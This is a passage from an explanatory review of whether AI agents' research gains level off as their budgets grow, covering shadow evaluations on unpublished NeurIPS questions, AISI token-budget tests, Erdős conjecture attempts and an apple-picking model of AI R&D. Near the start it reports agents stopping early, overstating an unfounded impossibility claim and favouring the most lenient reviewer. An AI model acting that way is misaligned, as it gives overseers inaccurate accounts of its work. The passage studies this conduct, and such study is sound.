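Kirgis and colleagues used no fixed measure. They ran "shadow evaluations," in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem. The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first is about personas, and its question is whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The second is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent's task there was to design an alarm that detects, without access to the correct answers, when the model becomes less accurate on new data.

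Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. It had five days, which the researchers later extended to six, $3,000 for model fees and separate credits for GPU time. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to handle practical matters, such as a bug in the harness, and to ask for papers that were easier to read. Yet the authors scored the personas paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

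Both agents settled on a direction early. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. It tried only one, saw some encouraging results and moved on after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It then argued that the alarm it had failed to build could not exist, and stayed with that argument although more than 100 hours remained. Viet Nguyen, a TabPFN author, called the step from a few failed attempts to this conclusion "a huge leap".

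The agents usually began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset and dropped it when the result was weak. Each round left them with a less interesting idea. The human experts found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first attempts, so a lack of starting ideas doesn't explain the outcome.

### Negative reviews and unspent budgets

The harness also included an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. In fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims, adding caveats and running extra checks. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

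The personas agent did make some larger changes. After its paper scored 3 out of 10 in the first review, it ran stronger experiments, including a comparison with a rival method that overturned the paper's main claim. During the extra day, it spent nine hours trying a new method on three GPUs, but the method failed. Neither agent abandoned its project and started again, even though both could have handed the question to a fresh copy of the model that had no record of the failed attempts.

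Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget left. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the personas run spent $1,130 and the TabPFN run $1,235, which matches the shares Kirgis and colleagues report. The agents could check their remaining time and money whenever they liked, and their instructions encouraged them to use both. Even so, one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have little sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text by people, who work far more slowly.

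Another run on the TabPFN question helps to distinguish stopping early from failing to make progress. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, Codex, inside a loop that restarted the agent with a new review whenever it stopped with budget left. This agent spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses. The agent had used most of its budget by the time it began to test a promising one at a larger scale, and only a few hundred dollars remained for writing. It found a real dataset to work with, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial data. But the paper again lacked a new contribution, so making an agent spend its budget wasn't enough to produce one. Because the model and harness had both changed, the run doesn't show what Claude Opus 4.8 would have done with the money it left unspent.

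Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or money would have changed the results much, though they didn't test larger budgets. They think more reasoning at each step might help, since trial runs with reasoning switched off produced much worse papers.

No one can draw a returns curve for these papers. The closest substitute is the AI reviewer's verdict on successive drafts, which was "weak reject" in all ten rounds of the TabPFN run. The repeated verdict resembles a plateau, but the scale is coarse enough to hide real improvement. The reviewer may also reject everything, which Kirgis and colleagues could not check because both of their papers were bad. The shadow evaluations are therefore only indirect evidence about L-shaped returns. They show what agents do with a large budget when they have no score to measure their progress.

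The sample is also very small, with two questions and five runs, including the two trial runs. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its memory each time. The agents also had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs, but its members still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or were locked into their first conclusions.

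The original papers also took months and far more GPU time, and nobody asked a human researcher to answer either question in six days with the same resources as the agents. A human might also have produced a weak paper under those limits, so the low scores don't show that people would have done better.

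## Cases in which more spending kept paying

The agents in the shadow evaluations gained little from large budgets, but on some other kinds of work, scores kept rising up to the largest budgets tested. The most systematic evidence comes from the UK's AISI, where McFadyen and colleagues gave 12 models far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. On three of the seven benchmarks, most models were still improving when they reached the token limit.

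### Larger token budgets

A run could use 5 to 30 million tokens on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, and 50 or 100 million on the two cybersecurity ones. The model could submit an answer, revise it and submit again, up to 999 times. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right.

The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the largest in common use to the one McFadyen and colleagues tested. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of the budget.

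| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
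| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

These gains came from giving the same models more tokens, so they are direct evidence about the shape of returns. The total gain on TerminalBench is small only because the budget rose by less than half a doubling. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times as large added a third of a point. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is the least certain, because it amounts to about one and a half of the test's 12 problems and varied widely between models.

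AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. This fits the results on *Humanity's Last Exam*, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 without it.

The steepest returns were in cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on a set of 71 tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget was increased 20-fold, so each doubling of the budget multiplied the horizon by about 1.6. Each doubling therefore added more hours than the one before, which is better than logarithmic returns.

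### Plateaus in older and newer models

Newer models plateau at higher budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off within the tested budgets, while later models generally kept improving. In an earlier post on cybersecurity tasks, AISI wrote that extra budget had rarely changed results until recently. Many models had plateaued quickly because they lost track of their work and couldn't recover from failures.

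A newer model can improve on an older one by doing the same work with fewer tokens, in which case the older model can catch up by spending more. It can also solve tasks that the older model can't solve at all, and extra spending won't close that gap. McFadyen and colleagues found that progress came mainly from the range of tasks a model could solve, counting a task only if at least two separate runs solved it. Newer models solved a wider range on all six benchmarks in this analysis, solved those tasks more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens on only four. An older model's plateau is therefore a poor guide to where its successor will level off.

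However, AISI notes that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the set.

### Many tasks and one task

A benchmark score can rise steadily with spending even if returns on each task are L-shaped. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, so a larger budget lets the agent complete more of the longer tasks. On any one task, the score jumps from zero to one when the agent succeeds, and more spending adds nothing.

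A customer with hundreds of separate tasks may get steady returns from more spending even if a laboratory working on one hard problem gets none. METR's speedrun curves resemble the laboratory's case, because the agents spent their whole budget on a single program. The AISI results are evidence against a plateau across all agent work, but they don't contradict the flattening in the speedrun.

The failed runs look much more like a plateau. The harness stopped a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. In the runs with feedback, where the model had been told that each answer was wrong, this rule ended 86 per cent of the unsolved attempts on FrontierMath and 99 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro. The rest ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, the rule ended only 61 per cent, which fits the continued gains from larger budgets on that benchmark. Because the rule also prevented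 any later recovery, these figures can't prove that the models had run out of approaches.

### Repeated sampling

An evaluator can start new runs instead of extending one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, coverage for one model rose from 15.9 per cent with a single attempt to 56 per cent with 250, or about five points per doubling. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 per cent. The model is long out of date, but the near-logarithmic pattern appeared in several models and kinds of task.

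The pattern follows from a wide spread of difficulty. If an attempt solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of problems, which a model solves in one attempt out of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000:

| Attempts per problem | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
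| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 25 points to coverage. If the model had a one-in-ten chance of solving each problem on each attempt, coverage would reach 99 per cent after 44 attempts and could barely rise further. Extra attempts also do not help with problems that the model has no chance of solving. Coverage keeps rising logarithmically only while there are still unsolved problems that the model has a small chance of solving.

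Further gains can also require many more attempts. AlphaCode, an early programming system, needed a thousand times as many attempts per problem to roughly double its score. It solved over 15 per cent of problems with 1,000 attempts each and over 30 per cent with a million, according to results METR cites in a review of ways to measure agents.

Coverage is useful only if someone can pick out the correct answer. A test can do this for code, and a proof checker can do it for formal mathematics. Elsewhere, developers often take the most common answer or let a second model score the candidates. Brown and colleagues found that both methods plateau after several hundred samples. If a model gives the right answer in one of every hundred attempts and the same wrong answer in thirty, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

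The speedrun has a reliable test, at least when the evaluator repeats the timings, so trouble choosing among answers can't explain why agents level off there.

At the largest FrontierMath budget, three of the newest models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) each solved more problems in one long attempt than when McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens among ten short ones.

### A geometry conjecture

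Mathematicians can check a proof however long it took to find, so extra spending has a good chance of paying in their field. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős, one of the twentieth century's most prolific mathematicians, made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, and a suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is

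n^(1 + o(1))

where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is fixed and greater than zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The construction uses ideas from algebraic number theory, a field that few expected to matter for this question. In the speedrun, METR would grade such a transfer from another field as a deep improvement. According to Quanta Magazine, related techniques solved other important problems within days. AI systems can therefore sometimes find deep ideas in mathematics, whatever limits agents in the speedrun.

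After experts had verified the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. This measurement varies the compute used on a single hard problem, which the benchmark averages don't do. But OpenAI chose this problem because a model had already solved it, so the measurement can't show what more compute would achieve on problems that no attempt has solved.

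A higher success rate doesn't always justify a larger budget. The expected cost of one proof is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. If doubling the budget raises that chance from 20 to 30 per cent, two attempts at the smaller budget are better, because at least one of them succeeds 36 per cent of the time.

### Sixty-eight open problems with known costs

OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much it spent on problems that its model failed to solve. A test from Epoch AI does include the failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with Erdős that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them.

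Five models had to prove or disprove conjectures in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

Epoch AI then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and various agent settings. These are the results of all the attempts together:

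| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of all attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The first $20,000 therefore bought two solutions at about $10,000 each, and the next $200,000 bought three at about $67,000 each.

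But the benchmark run cost more than that. GPT-6 Astra's prices weren't public yet, so the harness used a cheaper model's prices, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 reached $545 to $572. In this run, GPT-6 Astra disproved No. 1 for $405, too much to count towards the score. With the overspending included, the run cost about $37,000 and solved three conjectures. Spending the remaining $183,000 or so solved only two more, at over $90,000 each.

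The cumulative total was two solutions after $20,000 of spending, three after $37,000 and five after $220,000, or roughly one more each time spending doubled. That fits logarithmic returns, and the model stayed the same, so the gains didn't come from a newer one. But one lucky proof more or less would change the curve. The extra attempts were also unsystematic, and some of the money was spent on conjectures that GPT-6 Astra had already solved.

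No. 548 cost $363, less than an attempt in the benchmark run could spend, so a fresh attempt may have mattered more than a bigger budget. The successful attempt at No. 571 cost $617 and would have run out of money in the benchmark run. The agent settings also changed, so neither case isolates the effect of a bigger budget.

The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or 2 per cent of the spending, and almost all the rest went on failed attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures on every attempt, three on some attempts and 56 on none. If that split holds in larger samples, repeated attempts will soon have solved all the conjectures that GPT-6 Astra solves only sometimes.

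Solving a problem repeatedly doesn't always produce a new idea either. Erdős problem No. 1 concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. In a set of n powers of two like this one, the largest number is half of 2^n. Erdős asked whether the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22, and GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes. Its two disproofs appear to be essentially the same argument, though one cost more than three times as much as the other.

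Some of the failed attempts may have contained a correct idea. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that the proof about unit distances filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of those lines came from a deep result that the Lean library did not yet include. A larger budget can therefore pay for writing out a proof as well as for finding one.

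By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by anyone. Many came from a single OpenAI release that month. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that an unreleased model produced the results, almost all of them with one agent working from one prompt. The 12 further solutions suggest that waiting two months for a newer model achieved more than spending another $200,000 on GPT-6 Astra. But without the cost of OpenAI's attempts, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the model rather than from spending.

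### Terence Tao and the long tail

In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao gave a simpler explanation for most of AI's early successes on Erdős problems. According to The Decoder, he observed that the more of the work an AI system did, the simpler the solution tended to be. He called this partly a selection effect, because automated systems can be run on hundreds of problems and so are well suited to the many obscure ones, which often have straightforward solutions that nobody has looked for. Harder problems still needed humans and AI working together.

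The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts from the same month, in which only 1 to 2 per cent succeeded, mostly on easier problems. At that rate, each thousand attempts on separate, similar problems would yield 10 to 20 solutions. Returns on total spending could then stay constant even if further spending on any single hard problem were wasted.

Returns can flatten as the supply of easy problems shrinks, and would fall once it ran out, even if the agents are as capable as before. In a September 2026 comment reproduced by Willison (2026), Tao warned that people were mining the supply of good open problems in a non-renewable way.

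AI's successes are no longer limited to the long tail of obscure problems. Bloom had criticised the full list of Erdős problems as a measure of AI, because many of those that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. He made exceptions for the unit-distance conjecture and two other famous problems, and he chose the 68 conjectures to leave out the easy cases. Mathematicians had given most of the 68 a great deal of attention, though he warns that a few may have surprisingly simple solutions.

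### AI research

Within AI research, the largest reported gains came from changing the model. On Anthropic's language-model training task, the average speed-up roughly tripled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which came out about five months later. The series has only one result per model, so it doesn't show what any of them would have gained from a larger budget. Evidence that a single model keeps improving with more spending is more limited. It includes GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which kept improving for ten hours on PostTrainBench, and Claude Fable 5, which made half of its speedrun gain after the first day.

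Progress can also require both a newer model and a larger budget. AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks and made progress that earlier models could not.

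## A model of limited reach: the apple-picking account

A newer model can often solve tasks that an older one can't solve at any budget. This suggests that agents' progress levels off because they run out of improvements they can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) turn that idea into equations in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which treats the possible improvements to a program as apples on a tree. A human picks slowly but can reach all the apples, while an agent picks quickly and cheaply but only up to a certain height.

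Suppose a human and an agent start on identical trees and each pick four apples. The human picks from all over the tree and the agent picks only from the bottom, so the agent's tree has fewer apples left that an agent can pick. Most economic models of research describe a technology with a single number, such as the stock of ideas, and can't represent this difference. The apple-picking model tracks low and high apples separately, and its less obvious results all follow from this separation.

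### The equation

The model needs five quantities:

- λ (lambda) is the agent's reach, the share of all apples that it can pick.
- x_A and x_H are the amounts spent on the agent and on humans.
- r_A and r_H are the rates at which the agent and humans find the remaining apples within their reach.

Because each rate applies to the apples that remain, picking slows as the tree empties. At a rate r, spending x leaves a share e^(−rx) of the apples, where e is about 2.718. With a rate of 1 per $1,000, for example, the first $1,000 leaves 37 per cent of the apples and the next $1,000 leaves 37 per cent of those, or 14 per cent of the original total.

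Humans and agents both pick low apples, but only humans pick high ones:

apples remaining = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

The part of the equation that begins with λ counts the low apples, and the part that begins with (1 − λ) counts the high ones. Cunningham and Shetty also give a version in which apples can cluster at certain heights. In that version, λ is a height, and the share of apples below that height replaces λ in the equation.

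If all spending goes to agents, the equation becomes λ · e^(−r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ). More spending shrinks the low part towards zero, but the high part stays at 1 − λ, so the agent's progress plateaus. A human working alone leaves e^(−r_H·x_H), which keeps falling towards zero. The human therefore overtakes any agent that starts ahead, provided the agent's reach is less than 1. The agent starts ahead if λ·r_A is greater than r_H, because these are the shares of the tree that each initially picks per dollar.

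### A worked example

Suppose an agent can reach 30 per cent of the apples (λ = 0.3) and finds them at a rate of 1 per $1,000, while a human finds apples at a rate of 0.05 per $1,000. The table shows the percentage of all apples picked. The last column shows this percentage when the budget is split optimally between agent and human.

| Total spending | Agent alone | Human alone | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
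| $500 | 11.8% | 2.5% | 11.8% |
| $1,000 | 19.0% | 4.9% | 19.0% |
| $2,000 | 25.9% | 9.5% | 25.9% |
| $4,000 | 29.5% | 18.1% | 33.0% |
| $8,000 | 30.0% | 33.0% | 45.1% |
| $16,000 | 30.0% | 55.1% | 63.2% |

The agent's curve crosses the human's near $7,100, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. Doubling the agent's budget from $8,000 to $16,000 adds only about 0.01 percentage points. If a human took over at $8,000, the second $8,000 would add 23 points.

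The agent's returns also look logarithmic between $500 and $2,000, where each doubling of spending adds about seven points. An evaluator who stopped at $2,000 would see no sign of a plateau. This may be why METR could describe its speedrun curves both as L-shaped and as roughly logarithmic into the thousands of dollars.

The speedrun allows a rough check of the curve's shape. METR's horizons under three assumed human costs imply three points on the curve for each of its two best agents. If the lowest and highest points set the reach and the rate, the model predicts a gain at the middle point of 0.88 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 1.31 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. METR's figures imply 0.92 and 1.32 per cent. The fit is close, but with only three noisy points per agent, other curves that flatten would probably fit as well.

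### When to switch from agent to human

The best plan is to spend on the agent until the next dollar would pick as many apples in human hands. The agent's next dollar picks

λ · r_A · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A)

while a human's next dollar draws on everything that remains:

r_H · [λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)]

Setting these equal and dividing both sides by e^(−r_H·x_H) gives

λ · r_A · e^(−r_A·x_A) = r_H · [λ · e^(−r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)]

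Moving the terms with e^(−r_A·x_A) to one side and taking logarithms then gives the agent spending at which to switch:

x_A = (1 / r_A) · ln[ λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) · r_H) ]

In the example, this is ln(0.285 / 0.035), or about 2.1, so the switch comes at about $2,100. The formula no longer includes human spending, so the agent should get the same $2,100 on a new program as on one that humans have worked on for years.

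At the switch, the agent has picked 26.3 per cent of the apples. A human would have needed about $6,100 to pick as many, so the agent has saved about $4,000. METR (2026) calls this amount the cost saving and proposes it as an alternative to the expenditure horizon. On a graph of progress against spending, it is the widest horizontal gap between the agent's curve and the human's. METR considers it somewhat closer to an agent's economic value but harder to estimate, presumably because it depends on the slope of a noisy curve.

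The buyer makes the saving only once. In the table, the best division of $8,000 picks 45.1 per cent, which a human alone would reach at about $12,000. The saving is still $4,000, and it stays the same however much more the buyer spends on humans.

Speed and reach affect the two measures differently. An agent ten times as fast would raise the saving from $4,000 to about $6,600, but the horizon would stay near $7,100. Even an infinitely fast agent couldn't save more than a human would charge to pick 30 per cent of the apples:

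−ln(1 − λ) / r_H ≈ 7.13, or about $7,130

Doubling the agent's reach to 60 per cent at the original speed would raise the saving to about $14,000 and the horizon to $18,300. If the model is right, cheaper tokens and faster experiments do little for an agent that has already reached its plateau. METR similarly expected a more efficient harness to make little difference in the speedrun.

### Two agents are not worth two humans

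METR's example shows why an agent that can beat a human for $1,000 would not achieve twice the gain if it were run twice. An agent with $2,100 picks 26.3 per cent of the apples, as much as a human with $6,100. A second agent that continues from there with another $2,100 raises the total only to 29.5 per cent, because most of the low apples have gone. A human could have added those 3.2 points for about $900. Two humans with $6,100 each would pick 45.7 per cent.

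Earlier agent work also shortens the measured horizon. On a tree that no agent has touched, the agent's expenditure horizon is $7,100. If an identical agent has already spent $1,000, the horizon falls to about $2,700, and after $2,100 it is zero. An evaluator could conclude that an agent is useless when another copy has already done the work it can do. METR's speedrun agents faced a mild version of this problem.

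If humans have already spent $10,000 on picking, about 61 per cent of the apples remain. The agent can then pick at most 18 per cent of the original crop, compared with 30 per cent from an untouched tree, but it leaves only 42 per cent on the tree instead of 70. In both cases, it picks 30 per cent of the apples it finds. An agent may therefore stop far short of the human record if it starts from the original version of a much-improved program, but the same agent could beat the record if it starts from the humans' best version.

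The speedrun results are broadly consistent with this. METR's better agents improved slightly on a recent record, while Prime Intellect's August agents started much further back and never caught up with the human record. But the two groups used different tracks, models and budgets, so the comparison is loose.

Human returns stay the same in proportional terms after the agent has finished. In the example, $1,000 of human work removes 4.9 per cent of the remaining apples, whether or not an agent has been there, so the agent has neither replaced the human nor made the human faster. On a graph of the logarithm of apples remaining, human progress is a straight line, and the agent moves that line down without changing its slope. In absolute terms, the human picks fewer apples than before for the same money, because fewer remain.

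This matches the steady human cost of a 1 per cent gain in the speedrun, if "apples remaining" stands for training time. For problems where each further 1 per cent gets harder, Cunningham and Shetty connect the model to Jones's equation for research. They define the level of technology as

A = [ln(1 / apples remaining)]^(1/β)

where β, which must be greater than zero here, again measures how much harder progress becomes. For a human working alone, this gives (r_H·x_H)^(1/β), so a 1 per cent increase in total spending always raises A by about 1/β per cent. For an agent working alone, that percentage shrinks towards zero as the low apples run out.

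### A week or a month of human work

Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of what agents could contribute to well-studied optimisation problems in March 2026. In their introduction, they put it at about one week of professional work. In a later passage, which they describe as a very loose reading of the evidence, they put it at around a month. They support the lower figure by citing the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who tentatively estimated an AI's progress on one task at between a few days and a bit over a week.

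At METR's rate of $150 an hour, a 40-hour week costs $6,000 and four weeks cost $24,000. With the human rate from the worked example, an agent in the model can reach 26 per cent of the apples if its total contribution is worth a week, and 70 per cent if it is worth a month.

METR's later speedrun horizons fit the lower figure better. The longest equals only about half a week of human work, although earlier AI improvements in the program may have shortened it.

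Agents' reach probably varies from problem to problem. Cunningham and Shetty sketch a separate tree for each part of AI development. They place most of the apples high up in the tree for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive in pre-training, so progress may take deep human thought. They expect agents to do better at improving prompts and harnesses, where testing an idea is cheap.

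### Is an agent's reach fixed?

An agent may plateau because the problem has few improvements left, so a plateau alone can't show that the agent has limited reach. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a kernel that runs at 50 per cent efficiency, which neither a human nor an agent can make more than twice as fast. Evaluators therefore need a human curve from the same starting point for comparison. If the human curve flattens too, the agent's limited reach isn't the explanation.

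The definition of a low apple is also circular. Cunningham and Shetty call an apple low if an agent can pick it, so an agent that has stopped improving has run out of low apples by definition. Testing the account requires a separate measure of height, such as METR's grades for the depth of speedrun records. If agents found deep improvements as often as humans did, height in this sense wouldn't explain their plateau. METR considers the four AI records too few to tell.

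The sharp cut-off at λ is the least realistic part of the model. An agent may well find harder improvements too, but more slowly. Suppose the agent in the example can also pick another 20 per cent of the apples at a rate of 0.1 per $1,000, a tenth of its usual speed. Its curve then bends at about the same place but keeps rising, and its expenditure horizon moves from $7,100 to about $11,500. With many such groups of apples, each picked more slowly than the last, the curve could look logarithmic over a very wide range of budgets. Repeated sampling gives near-logarithmic returns in the same way, because problems vary widely in difficulty.

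The claim that a model's reach is fixed would be wrong if the same model, in the same harness and without outside help, kept making real gains far beyond the budget at which it should have run out of improvements within its reach. The long runs that Prime Intellect reported in August come closest to testing this, but the agents started so far behind the human record that they may still have been finding easy improvements when the runs ended.

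Reach also depends on the harness. Cunningham and Shetty write that agents at a plateau need a stronger model or a better harness, and Safdar and Saadeldin's agent resumed its progress after changes to its harness. Cunningham and Shetty also sketch a version of the apple-picking model in which each generation's improvements help build a more capable successor with greater reach.

### Discoveries that affect one another

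In the model, picking one apple doesn't make another easier to find or change its value. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that people can direct their search, and say it isn't clear how much this would change the results.

An evaluator could check whether improvements are independent by adding an agent's changes to the starting program in different orders. If a change helps in one order and does nothing in another, the improvements are not independent. Independence already looks doubtful, because Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes in the speedrun that did harm individually but helped together.

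Cunningham and Shetty also assume that human discoveries never create new work for agents, although they think such discoveries do so in reality. A new optimiser, for example, comes with settings that nobody has tuned, so picking one high apple can make several low ones grow. In the model, an agent that has stopped improving gains nothing from a human breakthrough. To refute this, an evaluator would have to run an agent until it stopped improving, give it a new human discovery, and see it make further improvements of its own.

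The spring experiment by Prime Intellect came close to testing the apple-picking account. Its agents regained the lead once they had the new human records, as one would expect if human discoveries create new low apples. But nobody had shown that the agents had plateaued before the restart, so they may have found improvements that were available without the new records.

If human discoveries do make new discoveries possible for agents, switching once from agents to humans is no longer the best plan. A laboratory should instead run its agents again after each major human advance.

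### Mixed teams and limited experiments

The equation adds up the work of humans and agents but leaves out people who use agents as assistants. METR sketches a curve for such teams that lies above the other two, as it should if people use the agents well. But it cites evidence from 2025 that people can do worse with AI help than without it. Cunningham and Shetty expect that in the long run AI will replace human researchers more than it speeds them up, but say it isn't clear which effect is larger now.

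A randomised experiment in which only some researchers could use agents would test this assumption. The model would be wrong if the assisted researchers kept making faster proportional progress after the easy improvements had run out. METR says such an experiment would be difficult to organise but very informative.

Better AI assistance for humans can also shorten the expenditure horizon of an agent working alone, even if the agent is no worse. If assistance doubled the human rate in the worked example, the horizon would fall from $7,100 to about $3,400.

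The model also assumes that progress depends only on thinking, with no shortage of chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. When chips are scarce, an agent with good ideas may level off because it can't test them.

An evaluator could separate the two explanations by giving the same agent more chips but no more tokens. If the plateau moved, limited reach couldn't be the whole explanation. METR noticed informally that its agents ran slightly more ambitious experiments after it replaced one machine with four in parallel, so chips may affect which improvements an agent tries. But the agents' curves flattened even with all 32 chips, so a shortage of hardware is unlikely to be the main cause of the plateau in the speedrun.

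It is also unclear how well extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that an attempt to estimate this from changes in the prices of labour and computing was inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing, using agents instead of people to reduce the cost.

### Search on a bumpy landscape

Cunningham and Shetty treat apple-picking as a simplified form of a more general search over a landscape. Each point in the landscape is a possible version of the program, and its height is how well that version performs. They conjecture that agents are good at climbing nearby hills but worse at finding distant, higher ones. An agent on top of a small hill has a flat returns curve because every small step leads down.

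A landscape can represent combinations that the apple model leaves out. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds, and two changes each slow it to 101 seconds on their own but together cut the time to 97. An agent that tries one change at a time and keeps only those that help immediately will never find the pair.

How much intelligence helps depends on the landscape. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, an earlier draft, distinguishes three types:

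- On a random landscape, each point's height is unrelated to the others, so a searcher can do little more than remember which points it has tried.
- On a rugged one, nearby points have similar heights, so each test is informative only about its surroundings.
- A regular landscape has a hidden structure, so tests in one place can help to predict heights far away.

Cunningham expects AI to help most on regular landscapes and gives protein folding as an example. But an agent benefits from a landscape's structure only if it can work out what that structure is. If research agents mostly search for nearby improvements, regular landscapes are also where they should fall furthest behind a human who understands the structure.

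Terence Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, uses a similar image for mathematics. He compares AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any human, and so reach the tops of the lowest walls in a mountain range. Human climbers work their way up and leave markers for others. The machines either reach the top or fail, and have been bad at producing partial results.

The apple-picking and landscape-search models predict different results for repeated runs. In the apple model, all long runs of one agent that start from the same program find the same improvements and end at the same level. On a bumpy landscape, they can end on different hills, so the best of several runs may beat a single long one. In Srikanth and colleagues' experiment with a self-improving harness, later groups of runs ended at almost the same average score as the original run. This fits the apple model, but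 the later runs all started from a version the original run produced, so they may have climbed the same hill.

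## What the cases share and how the rival explanations fare

Limited reach is one of several possible reasons an agent stops improving, and the cases differ enough that they need not all share the same reason. The table lists the main cases that have a record of how scores changed as agents used more time or money. A dash means there is no known separate check on the gains.

| Case | Measure | Largest budget | Human curve | Shape of the agents' curve | Check on the gains |
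|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Normalised score | 32 hours per task | Individuals to 8 hours, then pooled attempts | Early lead, then slower gains than humans | – |
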